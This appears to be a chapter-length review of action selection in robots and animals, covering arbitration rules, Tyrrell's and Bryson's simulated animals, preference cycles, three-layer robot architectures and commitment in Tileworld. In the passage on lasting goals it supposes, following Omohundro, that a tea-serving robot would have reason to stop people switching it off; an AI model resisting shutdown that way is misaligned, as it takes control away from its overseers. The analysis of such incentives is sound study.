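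A robot that looks ahead and has a single fixed goal might still never reach it unless its planner finds a shortest route. In an example adapted from Jonsson and colleagues, a robot has to open a door and can also switch a lamp on or off. Its planner produces "switch the lamp off, then open the door" when the lamp is on, and "switch the lamp on, then open the door" when it is off. Both plans would work, but if the robot makes a new plan after every action, it will flip the switch forever and never open the door.

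Jonsson and colleagues found that if a robot can undo every action, it can move at random and will almost certainly reach the goal eventually, provided the goal is reachable. The robot needs very little memory and can choose each move quickly, but it may need a huge number of moves. For a problem with ten true-or-false facts, their general upper limit on the average number of moves is over 500 million. Random moves could make the logic puzzle unsolvable, because the robot can't change a variable once it has set it.

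### Kirsh on jigsaws and tea

David Kirsh had reached a similar conclusion about irreversible actions without using complexity theory. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), a reply to Brooks, he agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity requires no reasoning. He thought an agent could act without reasoning when it could perceive enough from where it was to choose actions with "no irreversibly bad downstream effects". Otherwise it would have to compare possible futures to avoid traps and dead ends.

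A jigsaw puzzle meets this condition. Placing a piece that fits won't prevent any other piece from fitting later. Someone who can't decide between five similar pieces can try one and see where it doesn't match. Kirsh called jigsaws perceptually hard but intellectually simple, since the difficulty is knowing what to look for.

Only part of making tea for guests can be done without looking ahead. Pouring and stirring need little more than attention to the cup and the spoon. But before that, someone has to work out how much water to boil and how many cups, saucers and biscuits to put out, which they can't see by looking at the next cup. The same is true when they load the tray, because they have to leave room for what is still to come and consider how steady the tray will be on the way to the parlor.

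Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that were likely to fail the test:

- dealing with other agents, which often means predicting what they will do
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as taking precautions against a future danger
- understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as when following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as rearranging a refrigerator to fit in a new pot
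- creative activities, such as musical performance and much of our use of language

Pengi is a partial exception to the item about other agents on Kirsh's list, since it plays against bees without working out what they intend. But the bees are easy opponents, because they change direction at random every few seconds and don't go out of their way to get behind an ice cube. The list also covers more than look-ahead, because Kirsh was mainly arguing that intelligent agents need concepts. Understanding a recipe, for example, may require concepts without requiring the cook to compare possible futures.

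Kirsh accepted that a creature might be "pre-tuned to the future" instead of having to reason about it. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a room whose door locks behind it, and the key hangs in the corridor. If the robot just drives toward the parcel, it will trap itself. Its engineer can prevent this with the rule "take the key before going in", so the robot doesn't need to look ahead. But a door the engineer didn't anticipate, such as one that locks only on Sundays, could still trap it.

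Kirsh pointed out that a robot in trouble can't easily go back the way it came, because on the way back it sees everything from the other side. It has to recognize a place or object from an angle it may not have seen before, which a detector for one simple feature often can't do.

### Does look-ahead require a lasting goal?

A planner needs a way to choose the best predicted future. A goal provides one, but it only has to last until the plan is finished. Shakey's operators could have told it to block a door with a box in the morning and to clear the same door in the afternoon. Each plan might have been perfect, but together they would have used battery charge and left the box where it started.

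In one respect, look-ahead makes it easier for an agent to change goals. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, could take a new goal without any change to the program, whereas a universal plan is built for a particular goal, so a new goal needs a new plan. But an agent can pursue one goal consistently without looking ahead, as Shah's tic-tac-toe table does until the rules change.

Long tasks require goals that last for a while. Someone making tea for six has to keep the number six in mind from filling the kettle to carrying in the tray. A robot that did the same job and understood what being off meant would have a reason to stop people from switching it off before it had served the tea. It would have no such reason afterward unless it also cared about something else. Omohundro's argument depends on goals that last longer than that, and an agent can need to look ahead without having them.

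Another of Kirsh's arguments gives some support to the idea that capable robots need a central way to compare their goals. In what he called the refrigerator model of desire, a robot opens the refrigerator and takes whatever satisfies its strongest need at that moment. Kirsh thought this model would fail for a robot with many desires. He would choose a voucher for a five-course lunch over a dismal breakfast now, and the choice might also depend on taste, comfort and diet. No short, fixed order of priority covers all of these, so he concluded that the robot must represent its desires and weigh them against each other.

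That is a reasonable argument for having some way to weigh options, but the weighing could still be inconsistent. The robot might give up a little taste for a healthier meal on Monday and make the opposite trade on Tuesday, much as Grace's assistant program did with the gym memberships.

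## How competing behaviors are reconciled, and whether the result is consistent

Even a simple robot faces a version of Kirsh's problem when two of its behaviors send different commands to the same wheels. Arbitration is the method for choosing which behavior gets control or for combining the outputs of several. If a good arbitration rule is enough to make a robot's choices consistent, the robot can be coherent without storing any goal.

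### Fixed priorities and summed movements

The simplest method is a fixed order of priority. The engineer ranks the behaviors by importance, and at each moment the robot runs the highest-ranked one whose trigger is on. Brooks's robots Allen and Herbert worked roughly this way, and some animals may too. Tyrrell's *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993) describes a sea slug whose behaviors have a fairly strict order that doesn't seem to depend on how short of food it is.

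Ranking behaviors in a fixed order takes little computation, but the ranking doesn't account for amounts, such as how low the battery is or how far the robot still has to go. Suppose a delivery robot ranks charging above delivering and goes to charge whenever its battery is below 20%. If the battery drops to 19% when the robot is a meter from the customer's door, it turns back to charge without delivering the parcel.

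Ronald Arkin's robots combined behaviors instead of choosing between them. Each behavior produces an arrow, or vector, that gives a direction and a strength, and the robot moves along the weighted sum:

V = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is the arrow from the first behavior and g₁ is the weight the engineer gives it. Suppose a destination to the east pulls the robot with a strength of 1, and a box directly in the way pushes it west with a strength of 4/d², where d is the distance to the box in meters. At 4 m the push is 0.25, so the robot keeps going. At 2 m the push is 1, the arrows cancel, and the robot stops, as Allen did in front of walls.

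One remedy is to add a small random arrow. This gets the robot past a single box, because once the robot is slightly to one side, the box pushes it farther that way. In a U-shaped dead end, however, the side walls push it back toward the middle, where it may stay for a long time. Roboticists call such a place a local minimum. Adding arrows can also produce a movement that no behavior would produce alone, such as heading for a tree when one behavior steers left around it and another steers right.

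### Walking back and forth between food and water

A robot can also measure its needs and always serve the largest. Suppose such a robot starts midway between food and water that are 10 m apart. It needs five units of each and goes to the food when the needs are equal.

The agent walks 5 m to the food and eats one unit. It now needs four units of food and five of water, so it walks 10 m to the water and drinks one unit. The needs are equal again, so it walks 10 m back to the food. By the time it has everything it needs, it has crossed between the food and water nine times and walked 5 + 9 × 10 = 95 m. If it had eaten all five units before going to the water, it would have walked 5 + 10 = 15 m for the same result. Tyrrell calls this oscillation dithering.

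Dithering is a dominated strategy here, even if the robot doesn't mind walking. We compare the two strategies by distance walked, ignoring the time spent eating and drinking. After 5 m, a robot that eats all the food it needs before going to drink needs no more food, while a dithering robot still needs four units. After 15 m, the first robot needs no food or water, while the dithering robot needs four units of each. At no point is the dithering robot less hungry or less thirsty. The robot's preferences, if it has any, are presumably for less hunger and thirst, so dithering leaves it worse off by its own preferences, much like an agent in a money pump, although here no one profits from the loss.

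The robot's preferences aren't circular, though, because at each moment it ranks two needs by size, and a ranking by size is always transitive. The waste comes from the sequence of choices, as in Grace's company with three chief executives who cancel each other's projects. Testing the robot only on choices between pairs of options would not reveal the problem.

A margin for switching fixes it. The robot keeps serving one need until it has met that need completely, or until the other need is larger by at least the margin:

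| Margin | Distance walked |
|---|---|
| None | 95 m |
| 1 unit | 55 m |
| 2 units | 35 m |
| 3 or 4 units | 25 m |
| 5 units | 15 m |

With a margin of five, the robot's choices are as good as a route planner's. It has to remember which need it is serving, but it has no internal representation of having met both needs or of a short walk.

Tyrrell used a remedy that doesn't even require that much memory. In one of the simulated animals in the thesis, the drive to get water was

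0.95 × (need + need × nearness)

where "nearness" stands for how strongly the animal perceives or remembers water. In the example above, if nearness is 1 at a source and 0 at the other one, the robot walks 35 m, because each unit of need counts double when it is standing next to what it needs.

These fixes work only as well as the engineer's guess about the conditions. If the robot needed ten units of each, a margin of five would make it walk 25 m instead of 15. A large margin applied to every need could also be fatal, since an animal that insisted on finishing its meal would ignore a predator.

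### Passing activation and preferences between behaviors

Choosing a need doesn't settle what to do about it. A hungry animal might eat, walk toward food it can see, or go looking for some. Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, proposed that the choice could emerge from a network of modules such as "drink" and "approach water". Like the actions in Shakey's planner, each module has a list of conditions and effects. It also has a level of activation, which the network updates before each action:

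1. Each condition that holds adds activation to the modules that need it.
2. Each current goal adds activation to the modules that achieve it. Goals that the animal should protect take activation away from modules that would undo them.
3. A module that can't run yet passes activation back to modules that could supply its missing conditions. A module that can run passes activation forward to modules it would make possible. Modules also weaken others that would undo their conditions.
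4. Among the modules that can run and have enough activation, the most active one runs. If there is none, the threshold drops by 10% and the process repeats.

When a thirsty animal sees water in the distance, the "drink" behavior can't run, so it passes activation to "approach water". The network thus produces some of the effect of planning without building a plan.

The difficulty is how to divide the activation. In Maes's original rules, modules that achieve the same goal split that goal's activation. Tyrrell's animal had three ways to eat and one way to drink, so when it was equally hungry and thirsty, the "drink" module got three times as much activation from its goal as each eating module did. Adding a fourth way to eat would have reduced each eating module's share further, making the animal less likely to eat.

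Dropping the division caused another problem. All three eating modules then passed activation back to "approach food", so the same hunger added to its activation three times. For "explore", adding up the activation is right, because exploring may turn up food, water or a mate. But the network doesn't record which need the activation came from, so Tyrrell concluded that no division rule works for both modules. The animal also tended to walk toward water when there was food right in front of it. "Approach water" and "drink" kept increasing each other's activation, while "eat", which could run immediately, had no other module to exchange activation with.

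The roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton proposed another method, which Tyrrell extended. Their network is a hierarchy with needs at the top, actions at the bottom and steps such as "approach food" in between. Each part passes weighted preferences for and against the parts below it, and the network chooses only among the actions. Suppose an animal has a cliff to its north and food to its west. If avoiding the cliff takes sole control, the animal goes south, directly away from the cliff. In this network both needs pass down their preferences, so the cliff counts heavily against north, the food counts in favor of west, and the animal goes west.

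Tyrrell found that simply adding up the preferences did not work here either, again because one need could reach the same action by several paths. The extended version gives most weight to the strongest preference for an action and the strongest against it, and little to the rest. It also reduces the preference for actions whose benefits are delayed or uncertain. These penalties partly substitute for look-ahead, but Tyrrell set them by hand, and the animal itself makes no predictions.

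### Tyrrell's simulated animal

Tyrrell compared the methods in a simulated world where an animal has many competing needs. It has to find water and three kinds of food, keep its temperature steady, escape two kinds of predator, and avoid cliffs and herds. It also has to groom itself, return to its den before dark, and find and court mates. It often misperceives its surroundings, and its movements sometimes go wrong. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies. Each method controlled the animal for about 6,600 lives, divided among four versions of the world with different rules for perception, navigation and movement.

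| Method | Average matings per life | Range across the four worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted preferences (extended Rosenblatt and Payton) | 8.31 | 3.61–13.38 |
| Strongest drive wins | 6.23 | 3.29–8.78 |
| Hierarchy that picks one branch at each level | 6.11 | 3.48–7.79 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | 2.71 | 1.40–4.58 |
| Maes's spreading activation | 0.25 | 0.16–0.43 |

With this many lives, the weighted preferences' lead is very unlikely to be luck. But more than half of that lead comes from one world, and in the world where every method except Maes's got its lowest score, the top three were close. Tyrrell tuned all the methods by hand, spending about the same time on each, and considered small differences in score weak evidence. The details mattered a great deal. The version that simply added up preferences scored zero because the animal preferred moving toward things over using them.

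In the biologist Konrad Lorenz's model, each drive works like a water tank that fills for as long as the need lasts and drains when the animal acts on the drive. Tyrrell thought the resulting behavior looked more "single-minded" and purposive than that of any other method, yet it led to less than half as many matings as simply following the strongest drive.

The level in a tank depends on both how large a need is now and how long the animal has had it. An animal that has been slightly thirsty for hours can have a fuller tank than one that has suddenly become very thirsty. Tyrrell argued that the past should affect an animal's choice only through what the animal has learned from it, since a good choice depends on the present state and what will follow. Sticking to a task is useful when switching takes a lot of time or effort, as when the animal must walk between food and water, but it can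 also make the animal persist with the wrong task.

### A simpler design does about as well

Of the mechanisms Tyrrell compared, the one that performed best comes closest to weighing everything centrally on one scale. Every need can influence every decision, and the activations are supposed to be roughly proportional to how much each action would help the animal reproduce. If more competent agents tend to use such mechanisms, a design that ignores most of this information should perform worse.

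In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested a program called Edmund in the same simulated world. Edmund checks a short list of drives in order of priority: fleeing predators, mating, getting home in the evening, looking around, and feeding. The first drive whose trigger is on controls the animal for one small action, and then the program checks the list again. Going home and looking around wait at least five cycles before they can run again, so that they don't block the drives below them.

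Bryson began with a program that only pursued, courted and mated. The animal lived less than half a day on average but mated slightly more than twice, which was far better than Maes's network. After Bryson added the other behaviors, the animal often froze in front of catlike predators and died, so Bryson stopped it from freezing near them. When Bryson weakened its preference for shelter, it wandered so far that it couldn't find its den at night, and it needed a new rule for getting its bearings.

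The final version played 6,600 lives. Bryson also ran both programs in worlds with much less food:

| World | Edmund | Tyrrell's winner | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's winner, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

The two averaged about the same over the four original worlds, at 8.5 and 8.3, and the difference was not statistically significant. Edmund did significantly better in three of the worlds and significantly worse in the fourth. When food was scarce, its overall lead was large. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 numerical thresholds compared with 264 weights and more than 300 nodes in Tyrrell's network.

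The comparison isn't entirely even. Bryson had a score to beat, chose six of the thresholds by trying 4,400 random combinations, and redesigned part of the program after seeing it lose in the third variant. Nobody retuned Tyrrell's network for scarce food. A similar search through its weights might have improved it considerably, but there are many more weights to search. This illustrates Bryson's point that a mechanism that takes everything into account is hard to get right, for evolution as well as for engineers, so ignoring some information can be worth the loss.

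Tyrrell and Bryson each wanted the animal to mate as often as possible, but neither of their programs contains that goal. The designers themselves worked to improve the animal's choices, and they brought two quite different mechanisms to about the same level of performance. This is some evidence against the idea that an engineer must put all of an agent's needs on one scale when there are many. The evidence is limited because the animal's needs never changed and the designers knew them in advance.

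### Maximizing utility with no goal inside

David McFarland and Thomas Bösser took this sort of result much further in *Intelligent behavior in animals and robots*. They call behavior intelligent because of its outcome, whatever mechanism produces it. Every activity has costs as well as benefits. An animal that is eating, for example, is less able to watch for predators. Natural selection favors animals that make these trade-offs well. Customers have a similar effect on robots, because they stop buying the ones that waste time or break things. A well-adapted animal or robot should therefore behave as if it were maximizing a utility function that weighs these costs and benefits, even if only simple rules produce its behavior. In McFarland's terms, it could be goal-seeking without being goal-directed.

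The main example is a robot that divides its time between recharging, washing and putting away dishes, and cleaning floors and windows. The value of washing up grows with the number of dirty plates, and the value of recharging rises steeply as the battery runs down. One robot could calculate both values and compare them. Another could simply recharge whenever its battery is below 20% and otherwise wash up whenever there are at least ten dirty plates. If the second robot's designer chose those thresholds well, an observer might find that the same utility function describes both robots.

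In Times Higher Education's *Tin men in pinnies* (1995), the robotics researcher Benedict St Johnston complained that the book offers no behavior from a real robot to support its theory. He also objected that the function that combines the utilities is complicated and slow to compute even for four activities, and that the robot would have to count dirty plates, when computer vision at the time couldn't reliably tell plates from other things in a kitchen. These are good objections to building the calculation into a robot. They are weaker against the idea that utility can describe a robot that doesn't calculate it, and they may even make simple rules look more attractive.

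A more serious difficulty is defining "well-adapted." If we call an animal badly adapted whenever its choices don't fit a utility function, the claim that well-adapted animals' choices fit one can't be false. We can test the claim by choosing animals that have survived for a long time in their environment and checking whether their choices are consistent.

### Animals that choose consistently

Many organisms choose consistently, at least between two things at a time. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies and even slime molds, which have no nervous system. Male fruit flies, for example, ranked females from ten inbred strains in a consistent order. The worms met a more demanding standard. They chose between amounts of different foods as if maximizing utility, which also requires treating more of a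 good food as better. An animal can pass a test with pairs of single items without meeting that condition.

Transitive choices among only three options are weak evidence of consistency. Three pairs give eight possible patterns of choice, and only two of them are cycles, so an animal that chose at random would appear transitive 75% of the time. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish (90%) were transitive in their choice among three males, compared with about 30 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but it is only 15 percentage points. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites an analysis of many experiments that found violations of transitivity to be relatively rare, and mentions that they can occur when one test mixes different motivations.

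### Animals that choose in circles

There are some well-known exceptions. Thomas Waite reported in 2001 that gray jays preferred one raisin a short way inside a tube over two raisins farther in, and the two over three that were farther still, but did not prefer the one over the three. Sharoni Shafir had already found cyclic preferences in some honeybees choosing among artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. Melissa Bateson and colleagues found that hummingbirds changed their preference between two artificial flowers when a third was available. This is another kind of inconsistency, because a fixed ranking wouldn't depend on which other flowers are available.

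A jay could choose in a circle if it followed a simple arbitration rule in which it took the nearer food when the amounts differed by only one raisin, and the larger amount otherwise. If the smaller amounts were nearer, it would choose one raisin over two, two over three, and three over one. Each part of the rule seems sensible, and a bird that rarely meets all three options in turn would lose little by following it.

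Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued that some choices that look irrational in an experiment are optimal in the environment where the animal evolved. In the wild, the same options are often still there later, and the best choice depends on what the animal has already eaten, whereas an experimenter may think of each choice as separate.

An invented example shows how this can produce a full cycle. A bird must gain at least 4 units of energy before dark or it will die overnight. It has two chances to feed, and the same two places are available both times. Once it has enough energy, it can hide safely. There are three kinds of place:

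- A hedge always provides 2 units, but on each visit there is a 12% chance that a predator kills the bird.
- A log provides 4 units half the time and nothing otherwise, and is safe.
- A field always provides 4 units, but there is a 20% chance that a predator kills the bird.

| Places available | Best plan | Chance of survival | Best plan that starts at the other place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge and log | Hedge twice | 77% | 75% |
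| Log and field | Log, then the field if the log was empty | 90% | 80% |
| Field and hedge | Field | 80% | 77% |

The bird should start with the hedge rather than the log, the log rather than the field, and the field rather than the hedge. These first choices form a cycle even though the bird is maximizing a single utility function, its chance of surviving the night. This can happen because the bird is choosing between plans for the whole day, and the log is worth more when the bird can fall back on the field.

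The same rule can harm the bird in other circumstances. If the bird had only one chance to feed but still chose the log over the field, its chance of survival would fall from 80% to 50%. An experimenter could unintentionally create this situation by removing the other option after each choice.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* raises a related problem with the experiments. People can read a description of their options, but animals have to learn about them from experience, and the experience changes the animal. For example, a bird that has spent a week with a poor third option may be hungrier than before, and a hungrier bird can reasonably choose differently. So a change in preference is evidence of inconsistency only if the experimenters kept the animals' condition the same.

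These explanations are plausible, but if we are free to imagine past environments, we could probably find one in which any given cycle was optimal, much as Shah could find a utility function for any behavior. A fairer test would describe the environment first and then predict which cycles should appear. In the proceedings *Modeling natural action selection*, Houston, Steer and two colleagues aim to make such predictions for animals choosing between fixed and variable delays to food.

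Some preference cycles may be side effects of how an animal is built. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, nematodes preferred one odor to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The experimenters looked for doses that would produce a strong cycle, and traced it to the way odors affect each other's signals within single sensory neurons. The same species chose between foods as if maximizing utility, so an animal can be consistent about one kind of choice and inconsistent about another. If worms rarely encounter those three odors at those doses, there has been little selection against the cycle.

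Consistency can also depend on how much a choice matters at the time. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between pairs of foods when they were full, somewhat hungry and hungry. They were more consistent when hungry, and one of them, Ada, made several circular choices when full. Some of these cycles could be chance, since Ada seems to have faced each pair only twice in each condition, and a full monkey may not care much which food it gets. But the pattern fits Bales's claim that optimization removes inconsistencies mainly where they do significant harm.

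## Hybrid architectures and where they put goals and plans

An arbitration rule settles conflicts between a robot's existing behaviors, but it doesn't let anyone assign the robot a different job. Around 1990, several groups of roboticists who wanted robots that could take on new jobs arrived at much the same design, a hybrid architecture that joins fast reactive control to slower deliberative control.

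### Why the pure designs gave way

Subsumption had early success. Gat recalls that Brooks's robots were "zipping around the lab like R2D2" while the planning robots were still working on their plans. The high point was Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans, and Gat suspects that Herbert also marked the limit of what subsumption could do. There is no record of Herbert retrieving a can flawlessly, yet when Gat wrote in the late 1990s, no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

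Herbert needed a way to stick to its decisions. According to Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, the robot's arm blocked its camera when it reached for a can. With no can in view, the searching behavior would take over from the grasping behavior, and the robot would never pick anything up. A timer solved this by letting the grasping behavior switch the others off for a while. The timer kept the robot to its decision to grasp the can, although nothing in the robot recorded that decision.

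Gat also quotes Ralph Hartley, who had tried building a robot controller with subsumption. Hartley mainly complained that higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers can't design the layers separately, and a small change to the vehicle can mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had suggested that behaviors could communicate through the world instead, as Herbert's arm did when it waited for the wheels to stop. Hartley found that this seldom helped, because very similar states of the world can mean different things in different contexts. Stopped wheels might mean the robot has reached a can or is stuck against a chair. Hartley also thought that a low-level behavior should sometimes override a high-level one.

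Tooth, a robot finished in 1989, avoided some of these problems. It measured 30 by 20 cm and had two simple processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding their results. A year later, an outdoor robot called Rocky III did a similar task with the same method. Gat reports that the two robots ran many dozens of trials without failing, though Herbert had a harder task because it had to find its cans by vision.

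Tooth is good evidence that a robot can be very reliable without planning, but nobody could give it a different task without rewriting its program. So people wanted to add planning at least partly so that one robot could do many jobs, and not because robots were failing at the jobs they already had. *Issues on building software for hardware agents* (Hexmoor and Kortenkamp, 1995) contains a similar complaint, that reactive robots couldn't easily guide their reactions toward several long-range goals. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp were reporting on a symposium they had chaired, and they described a "surprising consensus" that robots needed three layers.

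### What each layer stores

In Gat's version, the three layers are a controller, a sequencer and a deliberator, which run at the same time as separate programs and store different kinds of information. The design separates the information this way because stored plans can go out of date, but a robot that stores nothing has no record of a wall once its sonar loses the echo.

The cycle times in this table are from 3T, a version of the design that Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents*:

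| Layer | What it stores | Typical work | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost nothing | Following a wall, going through a doorway | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | A record of the past | Choosing the next behavior, recovering from failures | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Planning a route, scheduling repairs | Seconds to tens of seconds |

The controller contains a library of behaviors much like those in Brooks's robots. Each calculation has to finish within a short, fixed time, and anything the controller stores should expire soon so that wrong information can't last. Each behavior should also detect when it has failed. Gat argues that engineers can aim to have every failure detected, although nobody can write a behavior that never fails on a real robot.

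The sequencer selects which behavior runs and supplies details such as a direction. It works rather like a person following instructions such as "go down the hall and take the second left, but if the door is locked, try the next one." It doesn't search or predict, because that would take too long. A universal plan could also specify which behavior to use in each situation. Gat objects that the robot often can't determine which situation it is in, and that such a plan doesn't take into account what has happened so far, which is often useful.

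The deliberator does whatever takes a long time, usually planning. The controller may switch behaviors several times before the deliberator produces an answer.

In a hybrid architecture, the planner needs a name for every behavior it might use. Bryson attributes this point to the roboticist Chris Malcolm, who concluded that emergent behavior is useless to a planner. Brooks's robot Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, but no part of its program corresponded to "sit in the middle of the room", so a planner could not have ordered it. Before a planner can use such a behavior, an engineer has to turn the apparent goal into one that the program represents.

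### How Alfred delivered the coffee

Gat's main example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot about 30 cm across with twelve sonars and a laptop on top. In 1993 it competed in a contest where robots had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had an accurate map of the maze and some information about where the pot might be, but it didn't know its own starting position. The task went roughly as follows:

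1. The sequencer starts the wall-finding behavior. The controller turns the robot toward the nearest object and drives forward until the object is close enough to stop it.
2. The object might be a box, so the sequencer starts the wall-following behavior and checks that the robot can follow the surface for 2 meters.
3. Alfred keeps following the wall while the sequencer records each turn. After every turn, the deliberator compares the list with the map. Suppose that "left, left" fits three places in the maze but "left, left, right" fits only one. After the third turn, Alfred has found its location.
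4. The deliberator plans a path to a place where the pot could be, and the sequencer chooses behaviors that take the robot there. If the pot isn't there, Alfred goes on to the next place. It has no sensor that can detect a coffeepot, so a person tells it when the pot is near.
5. The deliberator plans a path to the delivery point, and the robot drives there in the same way.

At any point along a smooth wall, the robot can turn too far toward it, so that the sound bounces away and the side sonar gets no echo. A simple wall follower would take the missing echo to mean that the wall is suddenly far away, turn toward it and hit it. Alfred's controller rejects any reading much larger than the last known distance and steers back to the direction the robot had at the last good reading. This usually gets the robot past an open door as well.

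If Alfred travels more than 2 meters without a good reading, the controller stops the robot. The controller has detected that the robot is no longer following a wall, but it doesn't choose what to do next. In a three-layer design, the sequencer can then try something else, such as finding the wall again, and it can call the deliberator if the robot needs a new path.

The goal of delivering coffee existed only in Alfred's upper layers, so its wall-following would have been the same if it had been delivering mail. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, and one person had written all its code for the contest in three days. Gat calls the planning "trivial", since it was an exhaustive search of a small maze, and thinks this simplicity is the main attraction of the design. Once the lower layers can handle walls and obstacles, a very simple planner is enough.

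Alfred came second in the contest's other event, where it had to leave a furnished office through whichever of three doors was open. It did this without planning. The sequencer directed the robot toward one door and, if it didn't get out within a time limit, toward the next. The sequencer only had to store which door the robot was trying.

### Whether the planner is in charge

Gat's ATLANTIS architecture and the 3T architecture grew out of the same work but give the planner different roles. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in control and calls the planner when it needs an answer, such as a route. The robot can keep moving while the planner works. In 3T, the planner turns the robot's goals into a list of tasks and passes them down to the sequencer.

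Bonasso and colleagues tested 3T on a simulated robot that maintained a space station. Every day, a supervisor gave it a list of sites to inspect or repair, and the planner put the work in order. Users could break things while the robot worked. When the fixture where the robot was supposed to attach itself failed, the sequencer chose another from a list. Sometimes the planner found that the new fixture was also convenient for the next repair, so it removed a move from the schedule. After more serious failures, the planner dropped all the work at that site, and after enough of these failures it abandoned the plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

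This robot represented its goals and could pursue them by other means when something broke, so it was robustly goal-directed, but it also gave up its goals. The engineers wanted a robot that would come home, whereas one whose only aim was to finish every repair, whatever the consequences, might have kept trying.

Bonasso and colleagues also describe long tasks that robots completed without the planner. One robot at NASA's Johnson Space Center searched a laboratory for people in shirts of particular colors, approached them and tried to recognize their faces. It did this for thirty or forty minutes while researchers tried to trick it by showing it the right color and then hiding it. Another robot, Chip, picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials and ran for several hours at a time. The sequencer was enough for both robots because the engineers could write the routines in advance.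 The sequencer still kept records, such as where the first robot had already searched and which trash Chip had seen but not yet picked up.

Bryson prefers Gat's arrangement to 3T's. Planning relies on search, and each additional behavior makes the search much larger, so it makes sense to plan only when a problem is narrow and the routines don't cover it. Bonasso and colleagues reply, in effect, that a sequencer can't predict how one task affects another. In the space station example, only the planner could have found that a new attachment point would save a trip. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how often the robot gets a job its engineers didn't foresee.

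### When it pays to reconsider

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that real agents need time to calculate which action has the highest expected utility, and the answer may be out of date when they get it. This makes it impractical for a robot to plan again before every movement. One remedy is to commit to a plan and ignore most options that conflict with it.

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such strategies. An agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while holes and other objects appear and disappear. The experimenter controls how fast the world changes and how the agent decides when to think.

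*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare "bold" agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider it, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. It found that commitment could be effective.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated their work in a more complicated Tileworld, where the agent also needed fuel and scored extra for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. The experiment had 7,854 runs, 51 for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. Each run was long enough for the agent to move 80,000 squares. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it perceived, while the most committed one seldom did so before finishing its plan.

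More committed agents generally scored higher. The most committed agent did significantly better than the least committed one at nine of the eleven rates of change. The exceptions were the slowest world, where scores varied a lot by chance, and the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything. The advantage rose with the rate of change, peaked and then declined. Pollack's explanation is that an agent in a slow world has plenty of time to think, so saving time helps it little. In a faster world, it loses more by spending time thinking. In a very fast world, it also loses a lot by missing a good opportunity, because it completes so few tasks.

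In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge got a somewhat different result. Their agent only had to reach holes on a 20-by-20 grid, and they varied how long it took to make a plan. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the world was moving about 28 times as fast as the agent. At that speed, a hole lasted only about 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, so a bold agent would often walk toward a hole that had already disappeared. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most because it made a new plan after every move.

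The two experiments don't really conflict. Pollack's agents had more to think about and lost time by thinking, which favors commitment, while the cautious agent won when thinking took no time. It is less clear why the cautious agent did worse in slowly changing worlds when planning took no time. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it is natural to stick with a plan when little is likely to change.

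They also built an agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. It kept going if

distance to the current hole < average distance to a square ÷ expected number of new holes

and reconsidered otherwise. Suppose the average distance is 8 squares and the agent expects that two holes have appeared since it last looked. It then keeps going if its hole is 3 squares away but reconsiders if it is 6 away. With free planning, this agent beat the other two at every rate of change. When planning was expensive it scored about as well as the bold agent but moved much less. This is a small success for weighing things on one scale, since the agent compared the value of thinking with the value of moving. But the experimenters gave it the rate at which holes appeared, which a robot in a real building would have to learn.

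A robot can also use a planner that it can interrupt. In a review of methods for controlling reasoning, Schut and Wooldridge describe a robot courier that has to visit a set of addresses. It starts with any route that includes them all and keeps improving it. If it has to leave early, it uses the best route it has found. The first few seconds of planning usually help most, so the courier can compare how much another second would improve the route with how much harm the delay would do.

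Commitment to a goal can raise an agent's score over a whole run, even when it leads to choices that look incoherent on their own. For example, a committed Tileworld agent may walk past a better hole than the one it is heading for. The margin described in the last section, which stopped an animal from walking back and forth between food and water, worked in a similar way. Both are reasons for an agent to keep a goal until it has achieved it, but not after that, since a Tileworld agent has no further use for a hole once it is filled.

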